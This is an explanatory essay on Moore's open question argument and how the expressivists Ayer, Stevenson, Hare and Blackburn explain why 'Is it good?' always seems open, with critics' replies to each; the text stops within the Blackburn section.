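# Why "Is it good?" always seems open: the expressivist explanations of Hare, Blackburn and Gibbard

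## Moore's open question and the claim that moral words express attitudes

The open question argument in moral philosophy concerns whether anyone can define "good" in non-moral terms. G. E. Moore set it out in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Other philosophers had proposed that "good" means pleasant, desired, or more evolved. Moore replied that whatever description they offered, a person who understood every word could still ask whether the things that fit it are good. He concluded that goodness is a property of its own kind, which no natural science studies.

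The argument belongs to metaethics, which studies what people are doing when they make a moral judgment. The rest of ethics deals with which judgments to make. Many later philosophers accepted Moore's observation but rejected his conclusion. Among them were the expressivists, who hold that moral sentences get their meaning from the attitudes, prescriptions or plans they express, and not from facts they describe. If they are right, "Is it good?" stays open because someone who asks it is not asking for another fact. R. M. Hare, Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard developed the best-known versions of this view in books published between 1952 and 2003. Their opponents, the cognitivists, hold that moral judgments are beliefs that can be true or false in the ordinary way.

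### Moore's argument, step by step

Moore wanted a definition of "good" that breaks a thing down into its parts, as someone might define a horse by listing its legs, head, heart and liver and how they fit together. He accepted that a dictionary can tell people how English speakers use "good", or that *gut* translates it into German, but he was not looking for that kind of definition. He thought that good, like yellow, has no parts to list. A physicist can specify the light vibrations that go with yellow, but nobody who has never seen the colour will learn from the specification what yellow is.

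Moore makes his case in section 13, which Shackel (2021) reads as an argument by exhaustion. Either "good" stands for something complex, or it means nothing, or it stands for something simple, and Moore uses the open question to try to rule out the first two.

If "good" meant "pleasant", nobody who understood the words could seriously wonder whether pleasant things are good, since that would amount to wondering whether pleasant things are pleasant. In the same way, nobody who knows that "bachelor" means "unmarried man" can seriously wonder whether bachelors are unmarried. But people do wonder whether pleasant things are good. A man who enjoys a rival's humiliation may ask himself whether his pleasure is a good thing, and looking up the words would not settle the question. So "good" and "pleasant" differ in meaning.

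Moore himself chose a harder target, the proposal that to be good is to be something we desire to desire. Pigden's *Desiring to Desire* traces this proposal to a paper that Bertrand Russell read in 1897 to the Apostles, a secret society at Cambridge. Moore tested it by asking, of some thing A, "Is it good to desire to desire A?" This question is about as easy to understand as "Is A good?" But on the proposed definition it would mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?", and nobody who asks it has anything so complicated in mind.

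Pigden reconstructs the whole argument from three premises. In the order in which they do their work, the steps are these:

1. For any non-moral description X, competent speakers can ask "Are X things good?" without misunderstanding the words.
2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see this on reflection.
3. So "good" does not mean the same as any non-moral description.
4. The meaning of a predicate is the property it stands for.
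5. So goodness is not the same property as anything a non-moral description stands for.

Steps 1 to 3 concern only words, while step 4 concerns properties. Many later philosophers reject step 4 because "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, yet chemists found that they stand for the same substance. Step 2 also has critics, because a correct definition can surprise people who already use the word competently. Expressivists reject step 4 for a different reason, because they doubt that "good" stands for a property at all.

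Pigden also distinguishes the open question from an older argument in section 11 of Moore's book, which readers often confuse with it. Suppose someone advises people to prefer the more evolved because it is better, then adds that "better" just means "more evolved". The only reason given for the advice is then that the more evolved is the more evolved. Russell, in summarising Moore, called this a barren tautology and said it could be no basis for action. The objection is good, but it applies only to people who offer a definition as a reason to pursue something. It doesn't apply to Russell's own definition, which was meant to explain why people who think a thing good are inclined to pursue it. The open question, if it works, counts against Russell's definition as well.

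### "Pleasure is good" and "to be good is to be pleasant"

Moore was attacking only moral identity claims, which are claims that being good (or right) is the same thing as having some described feature. An example is the claim that to be good is to be pleasant. He did not object to praising pleasure by calling it good. He pointed out that an orange is yellow, yet nobody infers that "orange" means "yellow" or that an orange is the same thing as a lemon.

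Moore believed that some true statement of the form "this is good, and this alone" could be found, and he granted that the things we desire to desire might all be good. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, seemed to Moore to have defined "right" as "conducive to the general happiness". Moore wrote that Bentham might still be correct that the greatest happiness is the proper end of action, but Bentham could not derive that principle from the meaning of a word. A hedonist, who thinks that pleasure alone is good, can therefore give up such a definition and keep hedonism, losing only one bad argument for it.

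### Two ways for a question to stay open

A question is open by meaning if someone can ask it without misunderstanding any of its words. This is Moore's sense, and his test is whether a speaker can ask the question "with significance". A question is open in practice if it is about what to do or favour and remains unsettled after everyone has agreed on the facts. Questions are often open in both senses, which makes the two easy to confuse.

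A question can be settled in practice but open by meaning. A convinced hedonist has already decided to pursue pleasure, but she can see that people who doubt its goodness are not misusing English. The reverse is also possible. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), allowed that people could invent a language in which every moral word had a factual definition. If its speakers defined "good" as "pleasant", "Is pleasure good?" would be closed by meaning for them, as "Are bachelors unmarried?" is for us. They would still have to decide whether to pursue pleasure, so that practical question would remain open.

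Stephen Darwall (2003) argues in *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value* that if someone describes a goal without using words such as "ought" or "reason", it is always "logically open" whether we should pursue it. But he thinks it is not open in that way whether truth bears on what we should believe. If Darwall is right, the meaning of "Is it good?" keeps it open, because the question is at bottom about what to pursue. Gibbard later develops this idea in his own way. Moore's examples by themselves show only that people can ask the question, not what kind of question it is.

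### The alternative Moore passed over

Moore's own answer was that the question is about a simple, non-natural property. A non-natural property is one outside the subject matter of the natural sciences and psychology. Moore thought that definitions in supernatural terms failed in the same way. Darwall (2025), in *Normativity in Contemporary (and the History of) Ethics*, gives the example of defining "good" as "loved by God".

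In section 13, Moore briefly considers the possibility that "good" means nothing at all. He replies that everyone understands the question "Is this good?", so the word must have a meaning. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the word is meaningless, but it does not address the suggestion that "good" has a different kind of meaning, as "hurrah" and "please" do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, Moore and his fellow non-naturalists neglected this option, on which descriptions fail to capture moral words because those words do not refer to properties. Moore came close to it in section 11, where he remarks that a person's use of "good" may certainly imply approval, but he sets the remark aside because he wants to know only what is good.

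C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards took up the option twenty years later in *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923). They distinguished the symbolic use of words, which is to refer to things, from the emotive use, which is to express attitudes and stir them up in others. In "This is red", the word "red" adds to what the speaker refers to, whereas in "This is good", in the ethical sense that Moore had singled out, "good" adds nothing to the reference and is only a sign of the speaker's attitude. In a footnote, they applied this to Moore's argument and suggested that the "something more" that no definition of "good" seems to cover is the word's emotional aura. They offered little argument for the suggestion, and they exempted anyone who does define the word, for instance as "that of which we approve of approving", because such a person, they said, is making an ordinary assertion.

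Ayer reached a similar view by a different argument. As a logical positivist, he held that a sentence states something only if it is true by definition or can be tested by observation. Claims about Moore's property fail this test, because no observation can settle a conflict between two people's intuitions about goodness. But Ayer also rejected definitions of "good" in terms such as "pleasant", using a version of Moore's own argument that a person can say without self-contradiction that some pleasant things are not good. He therefore treated moral concepts as "pseudo-concepts". On his view, someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states that the other person stole it and shows disapproval, much as a tone of horror would.

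### Expressing an attitude and reporting one

Ayer denied that moral judgments are about the speaker's feelings, though he is easily misread on this point. Expressivism depends on the denial. A guest who says "I am bored" reports boredom. This is a statement about the speaker, and it is false if the speaker is secretly enjoying the evening. A guest can also express boredom without stating it, through a tone of voice or a long look at the clock while talking about something else. The look can be insincere, but it cannot be false because it states nothing.

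Subjectivism holds that moral judgments report attitudes, so "Tolerance is a virtue" states that the speaker approves of tolerance. The view is cognitivist because such a statement is true or false. It also identifies being good with having the speaker's approval, so the open question counts against it. Ayer noticed that a man can admit to sometimes approving of what is bad without contradicting himself, which he could not do if "bad" meant "disapproved of by me". The expressive view makes no such identity claim. It holds that the speaker expresses approval without stating that he has it, so a listener who replies "You don't approve of it" does not contradict what the speaker said.

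Moore's other objection to subjectivism was harder for Ayer to answer. If one man reports that he approves of thrift and another reports that he does not, both may be telling the truth, and they have no dispute. Ayer admitted that his own theory had the same result. He answered that people never really dispute about values, only about the underlying facts, and that they resort to abuse when they have no factual arguments left.

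The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson gave a better account a year later in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). Suppose A wants to go to the cinema and B wants to go to the symphony. They can disagree without either having a false belief, because each is trying to redirect what the other wants. Stevenson called this disagreement in interest and held that moral disagreement is of this sort. Learning more often resolves it, because what people want depends partly on what they believe. But two people might discover every consequence of a public dole and still disagree about whether it is good, because one is sympathetic by nature and the other is cold. The question then remains open in practice, and Stevenson thought that only persuasion could close it.

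Stevenson credited Ogden and Richards as the source of his ideas. He added that the sense of "good" that matters to people must meet three conditions. People must be able to disagree about what is good; recognising something as good must make a person more inclined to favour it; and scientific method alone must not be enough to discover what is good. He based the last condition partly on Moore's open question. He argued that theories on which "good" describes someone's desires or approval fail these conditions because they treat moral judgments as information, when their main use is to influence. He compared this to the difference between describing a desert and irrigating it.

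Stevenson answers Moore in two sentences. To ask whether a thing is good is to ask for influence, and a person can still ask for influence however much he knows about the thing. This explains why the question seems open, but it does not fit questions people ask themselves. Someone who lies awake wondering whether it was right to break a promise is not asking anybody for influence. Stevenson expected readers to protest that they wanted a truth to guide them, and replied that he did not understand what such a truth could be about. That reply does not explain what the person lying awake is asking, and later expressivists needed an account of the solitary question too.

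Moore wavered over whether moral words express attitudes. In a 1922 essay he wrote that a thing's intrinsic properties seem to describe its nature "in a sense in which predicates of value never do", which Darwall thinks could have been written to suit expressivists. In 1942 he conceded that Stevenson's view had as good a claim to be true as his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he soon returned to his earlier position and could not imagine why he had considered abandoning it.

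### The general form of the explanation

Feelings and influence were Ayer's and Stevenson's particular choices. Without them, a more general argument remains, and Hare, Blackburn and Gibbard each fill it in differently:

1. A moral judgment expresses something other than belief, or something over and above belief: an attitude, a prescription or a plan.
2. A description expresses only a belief about how things are.
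3. Two sentences have the same meaning only if they express the same thing.
4. So no description means the same as a moral judgment.
5. Competent speakers sense the difference, even when they cannot put it into words, and so they find that every proposed definition leaves them with something to ask.

Moore invited his readers to try each suggested definition in turn and notice that it failed. Repeated failures give us reason to expect the next one, but they don't explain it. The expressivist's explanation covers both natural and supernatural definitions, including those nobody has yet proposed, and adds no new property to the world. Darwall, Gibbard and Peter Railton once called noncognitivism, the older name for this family of views, "the real beneficiary" of Moore's argument. Darwall's reason, given in *Normativity in Contemporary (and the History of) Ethics*, is that Moore's question seems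 to ask what attitude to take towards a thing, and a person who judges that she should have some attitude seems bound, unless something interferes, to have it.

Step 3, however, is plausible only if "express" is read strictly, so that a sentence expresses a state of mind because of what it means and not because of the occasion or the speaker's tone. "It is ten o'clock already" can express impatience, but impatience is not part of what the sentence means. "I disapprove of lying" and "Lying is wrong" can both express disapproval of lying, but they do not mean the same thing. Expressivists need to explain how a sentence expresses a state of mind in the strict sense.

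The argument also assumes its most controversial premise, that moral judgments express something besides belief. The openness of a question doesn't prove this premise, and supports it only if expressivism explains the openness better than rival theories do. Step 5 also needs support because it is a claim about psychology. Speakers could fail to notice a real difference in meaning, or feel a difference where there is none.

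### Motivational internalism and Hume's "is" and "ought"

Expressivists often appeal to motivational internalism to defend the premise that moral judgments go beyond belief. This is the view that sincerely judging something good or right is necessarily linked to being moved to act on it. Stevenson's condition that goodness must attract is a version of this view. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire. If both claims are true in a strong enough form, a moral judgment cannot be merely a belief.

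This is a different argument from Moore's. Internalism is about what happens in a person who makes a moral judgment, while the open question is about whether two expressions mean the same. A philosopher can accept one argument and reject the other. Russell's definition fails Moore's test but fits internalism fairly well, since people who desire what they desire to desire will want whatever they judge good. Internalism also faces an objection that doesn't apply to Moore's argument, based on the amoralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the amoralist as someone who apparently makes moral judgments and remains utterly indifferent to them.

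Hume also claimed that no one can validly deduce an "ought" from an "is". This is stronger than the claim that moral words have no descriptive definition, because one sentence can entail another without meaning the same. "Tom is a bachelor" entails "Tom is unmarried", but the two differ in meaning, since a spinster is unmarried too. Without Hume's claim, some description might still entail a moral judgment even if none meant the same as one. Expressivists can explain his claim in a similar way, by saying that the conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain anything absent from its premises, and that descriptive premises contain no attitude or prescription. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim has proved hard to state in a form that avoids counterexamples. Moore's observation does not depend on it. An expressivist who had to give up or restrict Hume's claim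 could still hold that no description means the same as "good", which is all the explanation of the open question requires.

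## Hare: to call something good is to commend it

R. M. Hare thought that Stevenson had neglected the question people ask themselves. Stevenson explained what one person wants from another when asking whether a thing is good, whereas Hare (1952), in *The Language of Morals*, gave priority to the person who asks himself. For Hare, someone who wonders whether he ought to break a promise is deciding whether to accept a principle that would allow promise-breaking in circumstances like his. Other people may sway him and further facts may help him, but he still has to accept or reject the principle. Hare's view was later called prescriptivism, because it holds that a moral judgment commits the speaker to a prescription covering all relevantly similar cases.

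### Commending a picture for its features

Hare gives his main argument against definitions of "good" in the fifth chapter of the book. A visitor to a gallery says, "That is a good picture because it has C", where C stands for whatever features she admires, perhaps a balanced composition and subtle colour. She is commending the picture for having C. If "a good picture" simply meant "a picture with C", her remark would mean that the picture has C because it has C, which is a tautology. Nobody could then commend a picture for having C by calling it good. People do this all the time, so the definition is wrong.

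Choosing different features would not help. If "a good picture" meant "a picture with D", the visitor could again commend pictures for C by calling them good, but someone who admired pictures for D could not commend them for D in this way. Hare concluded that every such definition leaves out the use of "good" to commend. He thought Moore was right to reject these definitions but had not seen clearly what was wrong with them. A person who knows that a picture has C can still ask whether it is good because she can still ask whether to commend it for having C.

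The argument doesn't refute Moore's own view, however. Nobody praises a picture for having Moore's simple, indefinable property, so if "good" named that property, none of the remarks people make about pictures would become tautologies. To reject Moore's view as well, Hare needed to show that commending is part of the meaning of "good".

### Two kinds of meaning in "a good strawberry"

A shopper who hears that a box contains good strawberries expects them to be sweet, juicy, firm, red, large and ripe. Hare called these criteria the descriptive meaning of "good" for strawberries. Other kinds of things, such as hammers, have different criteria, and people judging the same kind of thing can also use different criteria. The speaker still commends the thing in each case, and Hare called this the evaluative meaning. In the chapter *Commending and Choosing*, he describes commending as making known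 a standard for judging things of a certain class, so as to guide someone's choice among them.

Hare held that the evaluative meaning of "good" is primary, for two reasons. First, it is constant, so someone who has learned it can understand the word even where she doesn't know the standards. If a collector tells her that a certain cactus is a good specimen, she knows that he is recommending it, and she can ask what makes it good. Second, speakers can use the word's commending force to change the criteria for applying it. A grower who thinks that small, pale strawberries taste best can hold one up and say, "Now this is a good strawberry." Her customers may disagree, but they won't suppose that she has misused English. If enough of them come to agree, the descriptive meaning will change. Hare thought that words like "industrious", by contrast, have a fairly fixed descriptive meaning, and that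 the approval that usually goes with it is secondary.

For moral judgments, Hare tied this second kind of meaning to imperatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he defined a statement as prescriptive if it entails at least one imperative, with the help of factual statements where necessary. "You ought to return the money" entails "Return the money", so a person who sincerely agrees that he ought to return it accepts an instruction to himself. One objection is that people often admit that they ought to do something and don't even try. Hare first replied that such people either are psychologically unable to do it or are using "ought" in a weakened sense, without its full prescriptive meaning. This is hard to believe of someone who takes a second slice of cake while admitting that he ought not to. But the argument about pictures doesn't depend on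 this reply, because a visitor can commend a picture without being under any instruction to do something about it.

### Decisions of principle

If the meaning of "good" doesn't connect sweetness with commending strawberries, people have to make the connection themselves. Hare says they do so in a decision of principle. He imagines a man who foresees every effect of each thing he might do but has never learned or formed any principles. The man can still choose. If someone asks why he chose as he did, he may answer that he just felt like it and might choose differently next time. Or he may point to certain effects he was trying to bring about or avoid. If he gives the second answer, Hare argues, he has begun to form a principle, because anyone who chooses effects for being of a certain kind is beginning to act on the principle that such effects are to be chosen. He didn't need the principle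 beforehand, and he may not keep it.

Most people start with principles that others have taught them and revise them as they go. Hare compares this to learning to drive. An instructor teaches a learner always to signal before stopping. One day a child leaps in front of the car, and the learner keeps both hands on the wheel instead of signalling. Afterwards he accepts the rule with an exception for emergencies, so he has made a decision of principle in an instant.

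Hare thought that moral words have two kinds of meaning because of how people learn and revise moral principles. Parents cannot make their children's future decisions for them, so they teach principles, and these give "good" a settled descriptive meaning. When conditions change, through a long war or an industrial revolution, the old principles may lead to results that the next generation regrets, and it then has to decide which principles to keep. Hare used this to explain the dispute between objectivists and subjectivists. He thought objectivists focus on the fixed principles that parents hand down, while subjectivists focus on the new decisions that their children have to make.

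To justify a decision completely, a person has to describe its effects, the principles behind it, the effects of observing those principles, and in the end a whole way of life. Hare says that if someone could do this and the listener still asked, "But why should I live like that?", there would be nothing more to tell the listener, who would have to make up his own mind. The listener's question is open in practice, and it is also the most general form of Moore's question.

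Hare denied that such a decision would be arbitrary, since the person making it would have considered everything relevant. He said that calling it arbitrary would be like calling a complete description of the universe unfounded because no further fact supports it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because two conflicting complete descriptions of the universe cannot both be correct, while nothing in Hare's argument prevents two people from considering everything and deciding in opposite ways. He later tried to solve this problem by imagining an all-knowing "archangel" who reasons his way to a single answer. The charge of arbitrariness also assumes that reason can only find out facts, a view Hare opposed throughout his career. In *How to Decide Moral Questions Rationally*, he called this assumption the fundamental mistake behind fifty years of moral philosophy.

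### Why a judgment covers every similar case

A command can concern a single occasion. An officer who says "Shut that door" may leave an identical door open without being inconsistent. But if he says "You ought to shut that door", he implies that something about the situation calls for it, and he is committed to saying the same wherever the situation is relevantly the same. Hare derived this from his account of decisions. To judge that someone ought to act in a certain way because of the circumstances is to accept a principle that applies to every case that fits it. Borrowing from Kant, Hare said that to ask whether I ought to do something in certain circumstances is to ask whether I will that doing it in such circumstances should become a universal law. He changed Kant's question slightly, from what a person *can* will to what he *does* will.

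This gave Hare an explanation of supervenience, the principle that two things cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. The word "supervenient" entered modern discussion of moral language largely through his book, although he wrote as if others were already using it. If one picture is an exact replica of another, Hare argued, a critic cannot say that they differ only in that one is good and the other isn't. Likewise, nobody can call St Francis a good man and allow that someone else might have behaved exactly as he did in the same circumstances without being good.

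The impossibility looks at first like the one that holds for shapes. If two figures have the same sides and angles, one cannot be rectangular while the other is not. But the explanation is different. The sides and angles of a figure entail that it is rectangular because that is what "rectangular" means. Hare denied that any features of a picture entail that it is good. On his account, the impossibility arises in these steps:

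1. A critic who calls a picture good commends it for some of its features, even if she cannot say which.
2. To commend it for those features is to accept a standard by which anything relevantly similar is good too.
3. The replica has all the same features.
4. So she cannot consistently commend the picture and refuse to commend the replica.

These steps don't determine which standard she should accept. Hare could therefore hold both that a thing's goodness depends on its other features and that no list of those features closes the question of whether it is good.

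Hare's critics also find his requirement of consistency insufficient, because a person can apply an absurd principle consistently. The British philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out that never treading on the lines between paving stones would not be a moral principle even if someone always followed it and expected others to do so. She argued in *Is Moral a Dirty Word* that moral judgments concern human good and harm and have a particular seriousness. If she is right, Hare's account of what makes a judgment moral is incomplete. His account of "good" in general could still be correct, since people also call strawberries and pictures good.

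### Naturalist replies to the tautology argument

Naturalists hold that a purely factual account can capture what it is to be good. Foster, in *Ethical Naturalism Revisited*, defends them by arguing that Hare's reasoning would rule out definitions that everyone accepts. A geometry teacher tells her class, "This figure is rectangular because it has straight sides and all its angles are right angles." If we replace "rectangular" with its definition, we get a tautology that teaches the class nothing. The definition is still correct, so a definition can be correct even if substituting it for the defined word makes a sentence pointless.

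Hare's distinction between verbal and moral instruction answers the example. The teacher is telling her pupils what a word means, and a pupil who agreed about the sides and angles but denied that the figure was rectangular would not have learned the word. When we tell someone which sort of man is good, Hare held, we give him moral as well as verbal instruction. The distinction is sound, but it assumes Moore's observation that a person can disagree about which men are good without misunderstanding the word. The tautology argument therefore doesn't independently prove that "Is it good?" is open because of what "good" means. It offers an explanation to people who already agree that it is.

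Foster also objects that descriptive words can commend. A greengrocer who says that his strawberries are sweet, juicy, firm and red is praising them. Hare can answer that the greengrocer relies on what his customers already want. Calling the strawberries sweet would put off a cook who needs sharp fruit for a sauce, but calling them good for sauce would still recommend them. So "good" doesn't depend on the listener's tastes to commend something in the way that "sweet" does.

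Another reply uses Hare's own test of entailment against him. Hare said that one sentence entails another if accepting the first and rejecting the second shows that a person has misunderstood one of them. Foster argues that "good strawberry" has the descriptive meaning "sweet, juicy, firm, red, large and ripe strawberry", so anyone who agreed that a strawberry was all of these things but denied that it was good would have misunderstood something. If so, a factual statement does entail a value judgment. The grower who prefers small, pale strawberries is a counterexample to Foster's claim, because she understands both sentences and rejects the usual standard.

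It is harder to find such a counterexample when the standard is a moral one that everybody shares. *The Theological Frontier of Ethics*, one of the Gifford lectures on religion and morality, considers what we would make of someone who commends a man for his cowardice. Hare's answer was that "cowardice" already carries society's disapproval, and that a dissenter can describe the same conduct neutrally and then praise it. The lecture describes a dissenter who does this. He praises running away in battle and telling lies to avoid discomfort, and when people ask him what the point of such conduct is, he simply describes more of it. They would think that he had no moral sense, not that his moral standards were eccentric.

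Hare replied to critics of this kind that a language whose moral words had permanently fixed criteria would suit only a closed society, where nobody rethinks ultimate moral questions. The lecturer partly agrees. He thinks praise of cowardice is moral nonsense, and that this tempts people to call it verbal nonsense too. That is enough for Hare, because the meaning of "good" could then leave "Is cowardice good?" open even if there are conclusive reasons for thinking cowardice bad. But Hare has not shown that these reasons get their force from somebody's decision, and the lecturer finds it odd to suppose that people choose what counts as a reason. *Naturalism and analytic moral philosophy from Moore to Hare* quotes a related complaint from Foot, who thought, looking back, that philosophers had rushed to defend theses about commendation before anyone had looked closely at more specific concepts.

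Naturalists can also propose a definition as an improvement on ordinary usage. Hare considered and rejected this. He argued that a logician may define his own technical terms as he pleases, but "good" is the word he is studying, and if he gives it a new function he is no longer studying the same thing. Foster replies that scientists have defined everyday words such as "fish" and "warmer" more exactly without being arbitrary. They follow what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, in which the new definition must stay close to the old use while being exact, fruitful and simple. Foster is right that such a definition of "good" need not be arbitrary, but it would not explain why the question people already ask seems open, because it would replace the word they use to ask it.

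### The missionary and the cannibals

Hare's best test of whether people who apply "good" to different things mean the same by it comes later in the book (pp. 148–9). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar of their language, which translates the English "good" with a word that happens also to be "good". The translation is accurate, because the islanders use the word as their most general adjective of commendation. He can therefore talk to them about morals, and they understand that he is commending the people he calls good. But his choice of people puzzles them. He calls the meek and gentle good, although they collect no scalps, and the islanders are used to commending bold, burly men who collect more scalps than average.

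If "good" instead worked like "red", knowing its meaning would be knowing which features a thing must have for the word to apply. The missionary's word would then mean something like "gentle and not given to killing", the islanders' word would mean something like "rich in scalps", and the grammar book that translates one as the other would be wrong. When he said that a gentle man was good and they said that he was not, both could be right, and there would be no dispute. Hare thought this absurd, since they plainly disagree about how to live. Their criteria differ completely, but both sides use the word to commend, so this shared use must be what allows them to understand each other.

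*The Hare-Horgan-Timmons argument against descriptivism* traces the later history of the case, which Hare renamed in 1986 and which anticipated the "Moral Twin Earth" argument of the 1990s. In Hare's 1997 version, one culture thinks it wrong not to fight for one's country and another thinks it wrong to fight. He argued that naturalists must say that the two cultures mean different things by "wrong" and so do not contradict each other, which he called relativism.

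In *Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2012) finds a gap in Hare's reasoning. Two groups can mean the same thing by a descriptive word and still apply it to different things, because their beliefs may differ, as when two villages disagree about which mushrooms are poisonous. A naturalist could likewise say that "good" means "beneficial to human welfare" both on the island and in England, and that the missionary and the islanders disagree about what is beneficial. Hare's case therefore works only against a naturalist who builds each community's own criteria into the meaning of its word. Hare can strengthen it by supposing that the two sides agree about all the effects of scalp-collecting and still disagree about whether scalp-collectors are good. The naturalist must then say that one side has misunderstood its own word, which is hard to believe when the two sides can argue so intelligibly.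 Eklund also rejects the label "relativism", because an American and a Briton who disagree over whether something is "chips" may both be right, and nobody concludes from this that truth is relative.

The argument, as Merli (2002) describes it in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, also assumes that people whose words differ in meaning are only talking past one another. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow argue instead that whether two people really disagree depends on their attitudes, not on whether their words have the same meaning. Stevenson's example of a couple who want to spend the evening in different places supports this, because their disagreement needs no shared moral vocabulary. If Elliott and Isserow are right, the missionary and the islanders could disagree even if the grammar were mistaken. But a naturalist who accepts this explanation relies on the attitudes that Hare thought "good"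 expresses. The remaining dispute is whether those attitudes are part of the word's meaning or merely accompany its use.

### Searle's objection that commending is an act

The American philosopher John Searle pressed this question against Hare. He agreed that people who call something good are characteristically commending it, but denied that this tells us what "good" means. He argued that an account of a word's meaning must fit every kind of sentence in which the word keeps that meaning. "If this is good, then we ought to buy it" does not mean "If I commend this, then we ought to buy it", and "I wonder whether this is good" does not mean "I wonder whether I commend this." On Searle's view, commending is something that speakers do with certain sentences containing the word, just as someone might express impatience by saying "It is ten o'clock already", although impatience is not part of what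 the sentence means. Ring sets out the argument and tries to answer it in *Meaning and Deeds*.

Ring replies that Searle's paraphrases misrepresent the view, because "I commend this" draws attention to the speaker, while people say "This is good" to draw attention to the thing. The mistake is a version of the confusion between expressing approval and reporting it. On Hare's view, someone who wonders whether a picture is good is wondering *whether to* commend it; he already knows whether he has. This paraphrase also fits the sleepless promise-breaker.

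Conditionals are more difficult. Searle held that "I promise" does get its meaning from the act of promising, and he explained "If he promises" as supposing that the act takes place. Ring points out that Hare could say the same about "good". But this would bring back Searle's objection, because supposing that somebody commends a picture is different from supposing that it is good. Ring therefore proposes that "If this is good" means "If this is commendable". That is more plausible, but "commendable" means "worthy of being commended", and "worthy" needs explaining as much as "good" does. Ring also allows that "That is good" can be true or false. A cognitivist could accept the whole proposal and add that some things are, as a matter of fact, worthy of being commended.

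In *Meaning and Speech Acts* (1970), Hare tried to explain how "good" keeps its meaning in sentences like "If it is a good film, it will make money", though Ring complains that philosophers of Hare's generation never tried to. To understand this sentence, Hare argued, a person needs to know how to reason with "if" and to know that "It is a good film", on its own, is used to commend the film. Someone who says the conditional doesn't commend the film, but someone who then agrees that the film is good does commend it, and can conclude that it will make money. Factual sentences behave similarly, since "If the door is shut" doesn't state that the door is shut.

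The comparison is only partly successful. Whether a speaker states that the door is shut or merely supposes it, what is stated or supposed is the same. Hare explains what a person does by calling the film good, but not what a person supposes by saying "if it is good". Past-tense remarks raise a similar problem. A critic who says "It was a good film until they cut the ending" is not recommending that anyone choose the film now. We could say that the film deserved to be chosen then, but Hare would also have to explain "deserved".

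## Blackburn: moral judgment as a response to facts, not a report of them

Hare explained "good" by what speakers do when they call something good, and he had difficulty with sentences in which nobody is commending anything. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn starts instead with the state of mind of a person who makes a moral judgment, whether or not she speaks. He holds that a moral judgment is a person's response to what she believes about a situation, rather than another belief about it. He set out this view in *Spreading the Word* (1984), the collected papers in *Essays in Quasi-Realism* (1993), and *Ruling Passions* (1998).

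### Beliefs in, attitudes out

*Ruling Passions* starts from the claim that ethics is defined by its practical role. In a passage that Lacewing (2016) quotes, Blackburn adds that ethical knowledge, if there is such a thing, is more about knowing how to act than knowing that something is the case. He describes each person as having a moral sensibility that takes in beliefs about a situation and produces attitudes and pressures on choice.

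Suppose a shop manager finds out that an employee has been taking money from the till to pay for his daughter's medicine. The manager's beliefs about the money and the medicine are the input to her sensibility, and the output might be anger, pity, an inclination to sack him or a reluctance to call the police. Another manager could believe exactly the same things and feel only anger. They have different sensibilities, and neither has to be mistaken about what happened.

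If the first manager asks herself whether it would be right to sack him, she is asking how to respond to facts she already has. Learning that he meant to pay the money back might change her response, but she would still have to decide how to respond to that fact. Adding to the description only adds to the input of her judgment, when she is asking what the output should be. On Blackburn's view, this is why no description can mean the same as "right" or "good", and why the meaning of these words keeps Moore's question open.

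"What she did was courageous" seems both to state a fact about an act and to admire it. Blackburn treats such words much as Hare treated "cowardice". According to Lacewing, he thinks that on reflection we can describe what we are judging in neutral terms: she knew the ice was thin, and she walked out to the child anyway. He thinks we have to be able to do this if we are to ask whether such conduct deserves our admiration. This is plausible for a single act but less so for courage in general, since a person who didn't see what others admire in courageous acts might be unable to say what they have in common. But Blackburn needs only a neutral description of the particular case to explain why a verdict on it stays open.

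Realists hold that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. *An Ethical Dialogue* (Blackburn, 2023) has three speakers, one of whom objects on the realist's behalf that expressivism leaves out a step between the facts we take in and our response to them. Surely, this speaker says, we are horrified by the concentration camps because we see that they were wrong. Another speaker, a quasi-realist, answers that the extra step is unnecessary. According to this speaker, expressivists take in the horrible things done and respond directly with horror, while the realist takes in the same things, consults a separate realm of duties and permissions, and only then may feel the horror.

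This reply works against realists who think we must separately discover that the camps were wrong before we can feel horror at them. Other realists can say that noticing the cruelty of the camps is already noticing their wrongness. People also sometimes make a moral judgment before they have the matching feeling, or without ever having it. Someone may conclude after long thought that eating meat is wrong and still not be disturbed by a roast dinner. Blackburn can allow for her because the output of a sensibility includes pressure on choice as well as feeling, and she may stop ordering meat long before the sight of it bothers her.

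### Grasping a fact and deciding what to do

On page 70 of *Ruling Passions*, Blackburn argues that we have no conception of a fact whose "mere apprehension by itself determines practical issues". Apprehending a fact of any kind means representing how things are, and a person who has done so can still ask what to do about it. The argument therefore counts against Moore's own theory as well as the definitions he rejected. If goodness were a simple property that people detect by intuition, someone could detect it in an action and still ask why she should care. The expressivist in Blackburn's dialogue presses the realist on this point, adding that the hero of Plato's allegory, who leaves a cave and sees the Good, apparently comes back with no new way of persuading anybody.

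A realist can answer that moral facts are exceptional. If the fact is that the manager has conclusive reason to keep her employee on, she can't grasp it and still wonder whether there is reason to keep him on. She might still sack him, but out of weakness or perversity, not because the question was open. Blackburn's "no conception" is a challenge to make sense of such facts, not a proof that there are none. Realists who take reasons to be basic think they already understand them.

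Some naturalists concede Moore's point about meaning but say that goodness may still be the same property as, for example, promoting human welfare, just as water is H2O. In "How to Be an Ethical Antirealist" (1988), Blackburn doubts that equating the properties without equating the meanings solves the problem. Even if the two properties are one, two people can agree that a policy promotes human welfare while only one of them thinks of it as good. The identity of the properties doesn't explain what she thinks that he doesn't. Blackburn's answer is that she favours the policy. So a naturalist may be right about what goodness is and still need an account of what people are doing when they ask whether a thing is good.

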